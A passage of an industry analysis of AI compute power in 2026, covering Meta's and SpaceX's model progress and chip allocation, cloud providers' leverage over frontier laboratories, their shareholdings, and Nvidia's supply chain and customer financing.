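Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by changing the people in charge. He hired Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal, and had him run a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg also recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often in person and at great expense (Japan Today, *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team*, 2026). Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI laboratory for 12 years, left.

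The new team spent nine months rebuilding the software and methods Meta uses to train models. Its first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 52, which put it in the top five. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as small and fast by design, so size can't explain most of the improvement. Meta credits changes to the model's architecture, the training process and the choice of data. Meta's chip fleet also grew during those months, which would have let the team test more ideas, though Llama 4's developers had plenty of chips too.

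Meta also gave up its old policy of letting anyone download its models. Muse Spark was its first model without open weights, although Wang said Meta planned to open future versions.

### How good the Muse models are

Muse Spark was weaker at long agentic tasks and at coding. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work, it scored 1,427, compared with 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In July 2026 its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 69 on a coding-agent index, compared with 80 for the leader, GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

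Meta has since caught up on broader tests. Artificial Analysis has used several versions of its Intelligence Index, and scores are comparable only within a version. On one version, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 and GPT-6 Astra 61. In October Meta released Muse Wonder and the more expensive Muse Wonder Full. Muse Wonder Full scored 56, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Anthropic and Google have both released stronger models since then.

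People also like Muse Wonder's answers. 何 reports that in the last week of November it tied for third place on Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. But no Meta model ranked in Arena's top ten for front-end coding, which covers the parts of websites that users see. Neither Meta nor SpaceX has set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Meta is therefore close to the leaders in general ability, but seems weaker in coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

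### Advertising competes for Meta's chips

Meta Superintelligence Labs used about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. It shares Meta's fleet with the systems that choose posts and advertisements. One of those systems, GEM, is a large transformer, like the models behind chatbots. Epoch AI thinks such systems need a lot of computing power and probably make a lot of money.

Unlike Google, Meta had no cloud division when Epoch described its fleet, so almost every chip the laboratory didn't use was available for recommendations, advertising and other products. A precise split would be guesswork, but Meta can't simply switch those systems off, because advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 98%, according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026).

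That revenue was 26% higher than a year earlier, although the number of daily users had grown only 3%. Meta showed 10% more advertisements and charged 14% more for each:

1.10 × 1.14 = 1.25

These two changes account for nearly all of the growth. According to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026), Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that AI had already brought in significant extra advertising revenue through better recommendations. She didn't say how much of the growth came from AI, and a strong advertising market may have helped. Still, Meta would probably lose revenue if it moved many of those chips to its laboratory.

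The laboratory's own products need more computing too. In September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can fill in web forms, watch prices and manage a calendar. Li told investors that adding users would require "significant investment", though she expected Muse's computing to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

Zuckerberg wants to use AI for "personal empowerment" and says his rivals are more interested in automating knowledge work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. Meta has 3.64 billion daily users, so an assistant for even a tenth of them could use a great deal of new computing capacity. Meta might then have the most widely used AI without being the first to reach AGI.

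### Meta's spending and its partners

Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, about twice the 2025 total. In the third quarter it spent $34.9 billion, slightly more than the $32.8 billion its operations brought in (Meta, 2026). It would have to spend about $49 billion in the fourth quarter to reach even the bottom of its forecast.

Meta had $82.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, enough to cover such a gap for several quarters. It is also creating a class of non-voting shares, which would let it raise money without giving new investors a say in its spending.

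Meta's Prometheus data centre, where it trained Muse Wonder, has about a gigawatt of capacity. Meta is building a larger one, Hyperion, in Louisiana through a joint venture. Under terms it announced in October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta will rent the whole site, at first for four years, and can then extend the leases or leave. If it leaves, it may have to compensate the investors for a fall in the site's value.

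Meta will therefore rent much of its campus from an investment fund. The fund has no AI laboratory, so Meta has less reason than Anthropic to worry that its landlord will want the machines for itself.

### SpaceX and the Grok models

SpaceX merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026 in a deal valued at $1.25 trillion. xAI became SpaceXAI, then SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) in October. Musk made the October change after President Trump asked people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's “super intelligence” demand*. Some rankings still use SpaceXAI.

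Before the merger, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. Its first large data centre was Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated the capacity of its successor, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts and ranked it the largest AI data centre in operation. SpaceX's total computing capacity grew from 0.6 GW to 1.7 GW in the year to 30 September, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. The new total is close to the 1.9 GW OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

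SpaceXAI's Grok models improved quickly over the summer. In August, Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's two best models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). The score was up five points in just over a month and was 23 points higher than Grok 4.3's. Grok 4.6 cost only 84 cents per task.

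SpaceX couldn't keep up that pace. On 10 November Musk said the next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but gave no test results to support this, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. Even if he is right, Anthropic has already improved on Opus 5.5. By early December SpaceX was still testing Grok 4.8 with a limited group of users.

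SpaceX bought Cursor, the maker of a popular AI programming tool, in August to improve its models' coding. The companies had already worked together on Grok 4.5, released in July, which was the first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Grok 4.5 scored 76 on the coding-agent index, four points behind the leader and seven ahead of Muse Spark 1.1. The purchase gives SpaceX customers who pay for Cursor and probably useful records of how they program. But Grok still isn't a leader in front-end coding, where Grok 4.7 ranked 29th on Arena in late November.

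### Renting to Anthropic and Google

In spring 2026 Anthropic had more customers than it could serve, and Claude had frequent outages. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, visited Musk in late March to negotiate for computing power, Hindustan Times reports. In May Anthropic announced that it would lease more than 300 megawatts from SpaceX, part of a deal worth up to $45 billion. Dario Amodei also asked Meta for capacity. Meta debated the idea and decided against it for now.

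The lease has since grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic's payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, and Google reportedly pays SpaceX around $920 million a month, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Press reports value the Google agreement at $30 billion, or almost three years of payments at that rate. SpaceX also rents capacity to Reflection AI, a smaller developer.

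Together, Anthropic and Google would pay about $48 billion a year. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* reports that SpaceX's AI division had capital expenditure of $16.4 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, about $66 billion a year, the rent would cover almost three quarters of the division's capital spending, before the cost of running the infrastructure. The leases also helped the division make its first operating profit, $431 million, that quarter.

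In return, SpaceX gives up chips that its own researchers could use to test ideas or train larger models. It also strengthens a competitor whose models Grok has to beat. A shortage of computing capacity was one of Anthropic's biggest problems in the spring, and SpaceX helped to solve it.

Renting also means that SpaceX gives up income whenever it uses its chips itself. For example, Grok Bot, an agent that works in the background, had about 800,000 paid weekly users in October. SpaceX then tightened their usage limits, and Musk said on 1 November that the cost of serving them was "unsustainably high relative to revenue". Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026) notes that other laboratories would pay more for the same chips. A company that thinks this way will tend to use its chips where they earn the most now, which may not be in research that could pay off years later.

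### Starlink and data centres in orbit

SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, has about 11,000 satellites in orbit and 13.6 million subscribers. It made an operating profit of about $2.4 billion in the third quarter, which helps pay for the AI division. Starlink also gives SpaceX control over many people's internet access, but its satellites aren't data centres for AI.

SpaceX also plans to build data centres in space. On 25 November the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed it to launch up to a million solar-powered computing satellites, called Starmind. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to refuse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The objections included the risk that satellites would collide or fail to leave orbit safely.

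The plan depends on Starship, a reusable rocket that hasn't entered commercial service. On each of its two latest test flights, Starship carried 26 new Starlink satellites into orbit. It can carry at most 60 of them, and each should last about five years, as Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026) reports. If the same were true of Starmind satellites, SpaceX would need almost 17,000 flights to launch a million of them. After that it would need about nine flights a day just to replace the ones that wore out:

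1,000,000 ÷ 5 ÷ 60 ÷ 365 = 9.1

A much smaller constellation could still be useful. SpaceX hopes to launch its first Starmind satellites in the third quarter of 2027, but according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the first should be in place by 2033, which may be a regulatory deadline. Google and Starcloud have already put experimental AI satellites into orbit, but these are far from replacing a data centre. Anyone who builds AGI within the next few years will almost certainly do it with data centres on the ground.

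### Why more chips might not be enough

SpaceX could take back a large amount of computing power from Anthropic in 2027. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice once initial periods expire early in the year, according to *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196* (Parekh, 2026). By mid-year SpaceX could be training much larger Grok models on those machines while Anthropic looks for replacements at short notice.

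The decision would be expensive because Anthropic reportedly accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. Without that money, and with the same costs, the AI division would have lost about $4.6 billion instead of making a $431 million profit. SpaceX would then have to use money from its other businesses or from investors to buy new chips.

Meta could move faster because it wouldn't have to take chips back from an outside customer like Anthropic. It could give its laboratory most of the chips it buys next year and leave the advertising systems with what they have. It could also reassign some existing chips to the laboratory within weeks, although machines spread across many sites are better suited to experiments and serving users than to one very large training run.

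With extra chips, both laboratories could try more ideas, but their researchers would still have to choose which ones. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had an estimated one-fifth or so more compute than Meta's laboratory, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet Anthropic was already a leader, while Meta had not yet released its first Muse model. Meta recovered after it changed its researchers and methods.

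Meta and SpaceX recovered quickly, but a developer evidently doesn't need a fleet like Meta's to get close to the leaders. Artificial Analysis found that Moonshot AI and Z AI, two Chinese developers, also closed to within ten points of first place between early June and mid-July, although all Chinese companies together own only about 5% of the world's AI compute. Perhaps developers with fewer chips can catch up by copying published methods or using distillation to learn from better models.

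Getting ahead may require more hardware than catching up, since the leader has nobody to copy and must test more ideas that fail. If AGI mainly requires larger versions of today's models, Meta and SpaceX could become much stronger contenders within a year. If AGI requires new ideas or heavily automated research, both companies will first have to match OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, and SpaceX will have to decide whether its own researchers can make better use of its chips than Anthropic does.

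## Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle: the companies that rent out computing

Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle could control much of the equipment that AGI runs on without building AGI themselves. Between them they rent computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as to many businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

### Shares of the cloud market

TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that customers spent $167.7 billion on renting servers, storage and software platforms in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. That figure comes from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. The table compares Synergy's 2026 market shares with those in its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The Oracle figures come from ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*.

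| Provider | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% | 19% |
| Google Cloud | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |

AWS lost share even though its revenue rose 39% to $46 billion, because the market grew faster. Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025* reports that Omdia, which counts the market differently, gave AWS 32%, Microsoft 22% and Google 11% for the third quarter of 2025. Both firms rank the three companies in the same order.

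Some of the laboratories now appear in Synergy's count as well. SpaceX has about 3% of the market, and Anthropic has 2% because businesses build their own software on its models.

AI services make up about a third of the cloud market. The other two thirds, roughly $112 billion every three months, goes to ordinary computing such as websites, databases and company records. A cloud company would keep its power over those systems no matter who reached AGI first.

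### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 October 2025 a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia data centres disrupted services around the world. It began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that turns names into machines' numerical addresses.

AWS updates its directory entries automatically. One program, the Planner, regularly draws up a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, install the lists. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of the copies interfered with each other:

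1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, another Enactor installed a much newer list and started deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor installed its old list over the new one, because its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The clean-up then deleted the old list, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region.

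The software couldn't repair the empty entry, so engineers had to do it by hand. They restored the directory in a little over two and a half hours, but by then the fault had spread.

AWS uses DynamoDB to track the physical servers it rents out. When the database came back, so many servers had to check in again that the tracking system stalled, and AWS had no established procedure for restarting it. Once new servers could start, many of them had no working network connection at first. Automatic health checks treated this as a failure and took healthy machines out of service.

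The disruption lasted 14 and a half hours, and for almost the first three, customers couldn't file support requests. AWS finished repairing its data-warehouse systems early on 21 October.

The messaging app Signal and Amazon's video and music streaming were down for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*. The Nation Thailand's *AWS restores services after overnight DNS failure in US-EAST-1 region* (2025) reports that the outage also hit Amazon's shop. Snapchat, Roblox and the British bank Lloyds had problems too.

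Rented servers that were already running kept working, so a laboratory in the middle of a training run might have been able to continue if the run didn't need other AWS services. A laboratory that needed extra servers for a rush of users would have had to wait. Customers with copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies, although they were slightly out of date.

### What a cloud company can do to a laboratory

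A cloud company can also cut off one customer on purpose. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending it over posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for about five weeks. A frontier laboratory would have more trouble replacing its provider, because nobody keeps several hundred thousand AI chips idle.

Anthropic seems more worried about subtler pressure. It told investors that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Cloud companies that sell Claude can see Anthropic's prices and terms, and could consider these when deciding how much compute to give Anthropic and how hard to promote its models.

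They could also favour their own models. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic thinks they could do this by giving those models better prices, a more prominent place in the catalogue, closer integration with other products, or priority access to scarce capacity. Customers might never learn why Claude was slower or more expensive on a particular cloud.

A cloud provider can unintentionally hold a laboratory back. When Azure was OpenAI's only cloud, the companies' relationship grew tense because OpenAI needed more computing than Microsoft could supply, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. OpenAI then turned to Microsoft's competitors.

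Cloud companies also sell laboratories' models to many of their customers. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, up from 11% in 2023, and Reuters calculated that they kept about 16 cents of every dollar. At the end of 2025, cloud partners were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. If Amazon stopped offering Claude, Anthropic would have to move its customers there to another service and might wait longer to be paid.

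### What holds a cloud company back

A laboratory can sue a provider that breaks its contract, but a court case could take months. By the time the laboratory won, it might have lost its place among the leaders.

Using several suppliers gives better protection. OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with AWS in November 2025 and expanded it by $100 billion over eight years in February 2026. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, notes that Anthropic has added smaller suppliers, including CoreWeave in a deal reported at $6.8 billion. But none of them could replace Amazon or Google at short notice, because Anthropic usually has to book capacity more than a year ahead.

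The money a provider would lose is probably the strongest restraint on cutting off a customer. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter that ended in September 2026, almost 11% of its total sales, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion in unpaid bills at the end of the quarter, which Microsoft might struggle to collect if it cut OpenAI off.

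Microsoft doesn't say how much of the $10 billion paid for cloud services and how much was its share of OpenAI's revenue. Suppose OpenAI earned a quarter of the $35 billion it expects for 2026 and paid Microsoft the reported 20%:

$35 billion ÷ 4 × 20% = $1.75 billion

That would leave about $8.25 billion for cloud services, or a quarter of Azure's $33.2 billion in revenue. Microsoft would find it very hard to replace a customer of that size quickly, though it would be easier during a chip shortage than in a slump.

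### Competition inquiries in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30% to 40% of British cloud spending, and that few customers ever changed provider. Switching is technically difficult, and providers charged customers to take their data out. The CMA also objected to Microsoft's licensing terms, which put rival clouds at a disadvantage when their customers wanted to run Microsoft software.

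The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it write rules for each of them. Both companies rejected the findings. AWS said the investigators had disregarded evidence of strong competition, and Microsoft said the market had never been so dynamic.

In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether AWS and Azure should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. The Commission aimed to finish in about 12 months. Amazon said gatekeeper status could discourage invention and raise costs for European companies, and Microsoft said it was ready to contribute to the inquiry. By the end of 2025, neither the British nor the European inquiry had produced a binding rule for either company.

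Both authorities were concerned mainly with how hard it is to leave a cloud provider. Easier switching would help a bank or a shop more than a frontier laboratory, because a laboratory that was free to leave might still find no other provider with enough chips to rent out.

### Who owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic

The cloud companies also own large parts of the laboratories they supply. Most of the figures below for these stakes come from company filings. The figure for Amazon's stake in OpenAI comes from *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026), and the figure for Microsoft's stake in Anthropic is an estimate from *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026).

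| Shareholder | Laboratory | Stake | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 24% | September 2026 |
| Amazon | OpenAI | About 5% | August 2026 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7% | November 2026 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% | November 2026 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | About 1.3% | March 2026 |

Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to MarketBeat's *Why OpenAI’s IPO Plans Could Be a Massive Win for Microsoft* (2026). It held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring in October 2025, and its stake has since fallen to 24%. Microsoft hasn't explained the drop, but OpenAI has sold new shares to other investors. At OpenAI's latest private valuation of $1.3 trillion, Microsoft's stake is worth about $312 billion.

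In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion up front. The other $35 billion reportedly depended on OpenAI pursuing a stock-market listing or reaching an AGI milestone. Reuters couldn't verify these conditions, according to Republic World's *Amazon's $50 Billion OpenAI Investment May Depend on IPO or AGI* (2026).

Amazon had paid everything by early August, a month before OpenAI's president claimed AGI. OpenAI hadn't listed its shares by then either, but it had said in June that it had filed confidentially to do so, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That filing may have met the condition, or Amazon may have waived it.

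Amazon would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.8% if it converted all of its notes into shares. But it chose to stay under an ownership cap, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The percentages for Amazon and Google date from just before Anthropic enlarged its share sale, so the final figures are probably a little lower.

Amazon also had $15 billion left to provide under a financing facility that expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", AllMind AI reports. If Anthropic's flotation in November counts as one, the facility will expire in May 2029.

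Google raised its stake in Anthropic, previously about 12.6%, by leading the private share sale that accompanied the flotation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Microsoft bought shares in the same sale, so it now owns more of Anthropic than it did in March. Google also invested in SpaceX in 2015, long before SpaceX had an AI laboratory.

These stakes give the cloud companies little formal power. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. The shares gain votes if their owner sells them, as thezvi explains, so Amazon could pass voting power to a buyer but can't vote the shares itself.

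The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them, although it owned only 26% of the company after the restructuring. Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat on the board in July 2024, when competition authorities were examining the partnership.

The shares give their owners a reason to keep the laboratories healthy. At the flotation price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $159 billion and Google's about $147 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. But each stake is only around 5% of its owner's market value, so Google might accept a loss on its stake if it thought that withholding chips from Anthropic would make DeepMind the first to reach AGI.

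Amazon has less reason to take sides. It owns part of both laboratories and rents computing to both, so it would benefit whichever of them won.

### Their own models and chips

Microsoft and Amazon each have their own AI lab. Epoch AI considered both labs much less advanced than Google's and Meta's, and thought they probably used much less compute.

In October 2025, a new agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI on its own or with other partners. The next month, Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Microsoft can keep using OpenAI's models through 2032, so Suleyman's team has several years to catch up before the company has to rely on the team's own models.

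Amazon evidently doesn't expect its own Nova models to meet all its needs. It introduced Nova 2 at the end of 2025, but Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, also offers Claude and many open-weight models. OpenAI has also agreed to help develop custom models for Amazon's products, including the Alexa assistant.

Amazon's chips have been more successful. Its Trainium3, launched in December 2025, is four times as fast as the previous version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI*. Amazon can link up to a million of them in one cluster. It says customers save 30% to 40% compared with similar Nvidia systems, but this is the company's own figure, and customers who switch have to rewrite much of the software they built for Nvidia's chips.

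OpenAI has agreed to use about 2 GW of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, slightly more than all the computing capacity it was using at the end of 2025. The commitment was part of the same deal that brought OpenAI $50 billion from Amazon. Tom's Hardware calls it a notably independent endorsement, because Anthropic, the chip's best-known user, depended on Amazon's money. That seems too generous, given that OpenAI was getting money from Amazon too.

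As Amazon uses more Trainium chips, it buys fewer chips from Nvidia and its customers find it harder to leave. Most large clouds offer Nvidia's chips, but a laboratory that has adapted its software to Trainium has few places outside Amazon to run it. Trainium4, due in 2027, will reduce this dependence a little because it will work alongside Nvidia's chips in the same rack.

Microsoft started later. In January 2026 it introduced Maia 200, an inference chip, and said it would use the chip for OpenAI's models and for its own superintelligence team. Maia reduces Microsoft's dependence on Nvidia but not on Taiwan, because TSMC makes the chip.

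### Oracle's borrowed expansion

Oracle is in a much weaker position than Microsoft or Amazon because it relies heavily on one customer. Its contract with OpenAI, reportedly worth $300 billion over five years, would bring in an average of $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's entire revenue of about $57 billion in the financial year to May 2025.

Oracle can't pay for the data centres it needs out of its profits. It sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025. In February 2026 it announced it would raise another $45 billion to $50 billion during the year by borrowing and selling new shares.

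Oracle also disclosed in December 2025 that it had committed to pay $248 billion on future leases, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. The leases will run at least a decade longer than OpenAI's five years of payments.

Oracle would still owe rent if OpenAI left or ran out of money, and Oracle's lenders might have a say in who used the machines next.

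## Nvidia, TSMC and the other chip suppliers

Cloud companies can rent out only as many AI chips as the industry makes, and in 2026 the industry couldn't make enough. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that supply would remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. Nvidia designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power but owns no chip factories, and some of its suppliers would be harder to replace than Nvidia itself.

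### From lithography machine to data centre

Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, starts as a disc of silicon, called a wafer, in a TSMC factory. TSMC builds up the circuits in layers and prints the finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML's machines produce this light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into a glowing plasma. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss focus the light onto the wafer.

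ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, because its old rivals, Nikon and Canon, never brought one to market. Customers usually wait more than a year for a machine. If ASML stopped selling to TSMC, the effect on chip supply would be gradual at first, because TSMC could keep using its existing machines as long as it could get spare parts and servicing.

The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at 71% in the third quarter of 2025, compared with about 7% for Samsung. TSMC's share of leading AI chips is even higher. Engineers adapt each design to one factory's process, so moving a chip to Samsung or Intel would take a year or more of new design work and testing. Once production starts, a wafer spends about three months or more in the factory.

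The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. According to Counterpoint Research, SK Hynix earned 57% of HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%. Nvidia can usually make the three suppliers compete for its orders, but not when all three have sold their output in advance.

TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a thin layer of wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Nvidia has also made agreements with other packaging companies, including SPIL and Amkor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia supplies the networking equipment that lets thousands of chips work on one model. Companies such as Foxconn assemble the servers, and they are the easiest suppliers to replace because several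 can do the same work.

Nvidia has to buy much of this capacity years ahead. At the end of October 2026 it had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier. About 30% of that money is for purchases after January 2028. The latest increase came mainly from memory contracts.

### Nvidia's latest quarter

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of this, including $60.1 billion from hyperscalers. Rubin systems, in their first quarter on sale, contributed almost $20 billion.

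Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, which has an extra week, and growth of 75% in the financial year after that. Its forecast for next quarter assumes no sales of data-centre chips to China.

Nvidia also earns more from each new data centre than it used to. In August Kress estimated that a gigawatt of capacity was worth about $40 billion to Nvidia with Rubin systems, compared with $25 billion with Blackwell and $18 billion with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. A laboratory adding a gigawatt therefore needs much more money than it did three years ago, although it also gets far more computing.

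### Who gets chips first

Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling next year, while Nvidia could grow only about 70%. If she meant a doubling of sales, Nvidia's newer forecast of 75% growth would meet about seven eighths of demand:

1.75 ÷ 2 = 0.875

The real shortage could be smaller, because a customer who expects to receive only part of an order has a reason to ask for more than it needs. Some customers still have to wait, and Nvidia doesn't publish how it decides which ones. It names Oracle's cloud and SpaceXAI among the first to receive Vera, the general-purpose processor that accompanies Rubin, and AWS came next. AWS has also arranged to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028.

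Even without refusing an order, Nvidia could set a laboratory back against its fast-growing rivals by delivering its chips later. If a laboratory's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock did in the year to mid-2026, a three-month delay leaves it with about a fifth less than it would have had.

### Money for customers

By August, Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier laboratories. It also helps the laboratories borrow money. It announced partnerships with six investment firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from other investors, though the firms had yet to sign final agreements.

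Nvidia's largest guarantee supports OpenAI's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, which SoftBank owns, is developing the site and will lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia would cover any gap between the lease value it guaranteed and what SB Energy can recover by finding another tenant or selling the building, according to *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026). For example, if Nvidia had guaranteed a value of $10 billion and SB Energy could recover only $7 billion, Nvidia would pay the missing $3 billion, and OpenAI would owe Nvidia that amount. Nvidia could also take over the lease.

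Nvidia's payments can't exceed $105 billion in total. That is less than half of the $250 billion that press reports mentioned in July, according to Fortune (2026).

In return, Nvidia will be the site's only chip supplier, with limited exceptions. Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the campus could bring the company as much as $200 billion in revenue. The exclusivity may matter to OpenAI as much as the money, because OpenAI has agreed to lease the campus for 20 years and mostly can't use its own Jalapeño chips there.

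Investors worry that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. Huang denies that the Ohio deal is circular financing, and Kress argues that other customers could use the chips if a laboratory failed. But OpenAI would be most likely to fail in a slump, when other customers would be scarce. Nvidia could lose at most $118 billion under all its guarantees, less than the profit it currently makes in two quarters. It could probably survive that loss, although its profits would fall in the same slump.

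Nvidia also supports "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips. Before lending to a neocloud, banks usually want it to have a long contract with a large customer. Nvidia promises to pay for part of a data centre's capacity whether or not anyone uses it, so the neocloud can borrow without committing the whole building to one customer. If rental income rises above a set minimum, Nvidia takes a share of the excess.

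Kress expected Nvidia's neocloud partners to have 8 GW of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 GW a year earlier. Each successful neocloud gives laboratories an alternative to Amazon and Google, which design chips that compete with Nvidia's. Jon Peddie Research reports that Nvidia has also started leasing data centres, for about 15 years at a time, and has told investors it expects to pass the leases to other companies. Nvidia can then influence who gets powered buildings as well as who gets chips.

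### CUDA and Hugging Face

CUDA is the software that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's GPUs. Since Nvidia released it in 2007, developers have written a huge number of programs and tools that rely on it, so moving to a chip such as Trainium means rewriting a lot of code.

CUDA keeps small customers with Nvidia more effectively than large ones, so it protects Nvidia's sales better than its power over the leading laboratories. A hospital or a start-up has little reason to pay engineers to rewrite working software. Anthropic has good reason to, because a small saving on each chip adds up across hundreds of thousands of them, and it already runs Claude on four families of chips.

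In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. At its latest rate of profit, Nvidia earns that much in 18 days. More than 18 million developers use the site, which hosts over 3 million models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*.

Nvidia promised to keep the site open to rival chips and clouds. Lilly (2026) notes in *It's Official* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and called concentrated power the biggest risk in AI. The deal still needed regulators' approval when Nvidia announced it.

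Nvidia could break the spirit of its promise without closing the site to anyone, for example by making models easiest to run on its own chips. But developers can copy open-weight models to another site, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell their best models elsewhere. The purchase gives Nvidia more influence over the thousands of companies that build on open models than over who reaches AGI first.

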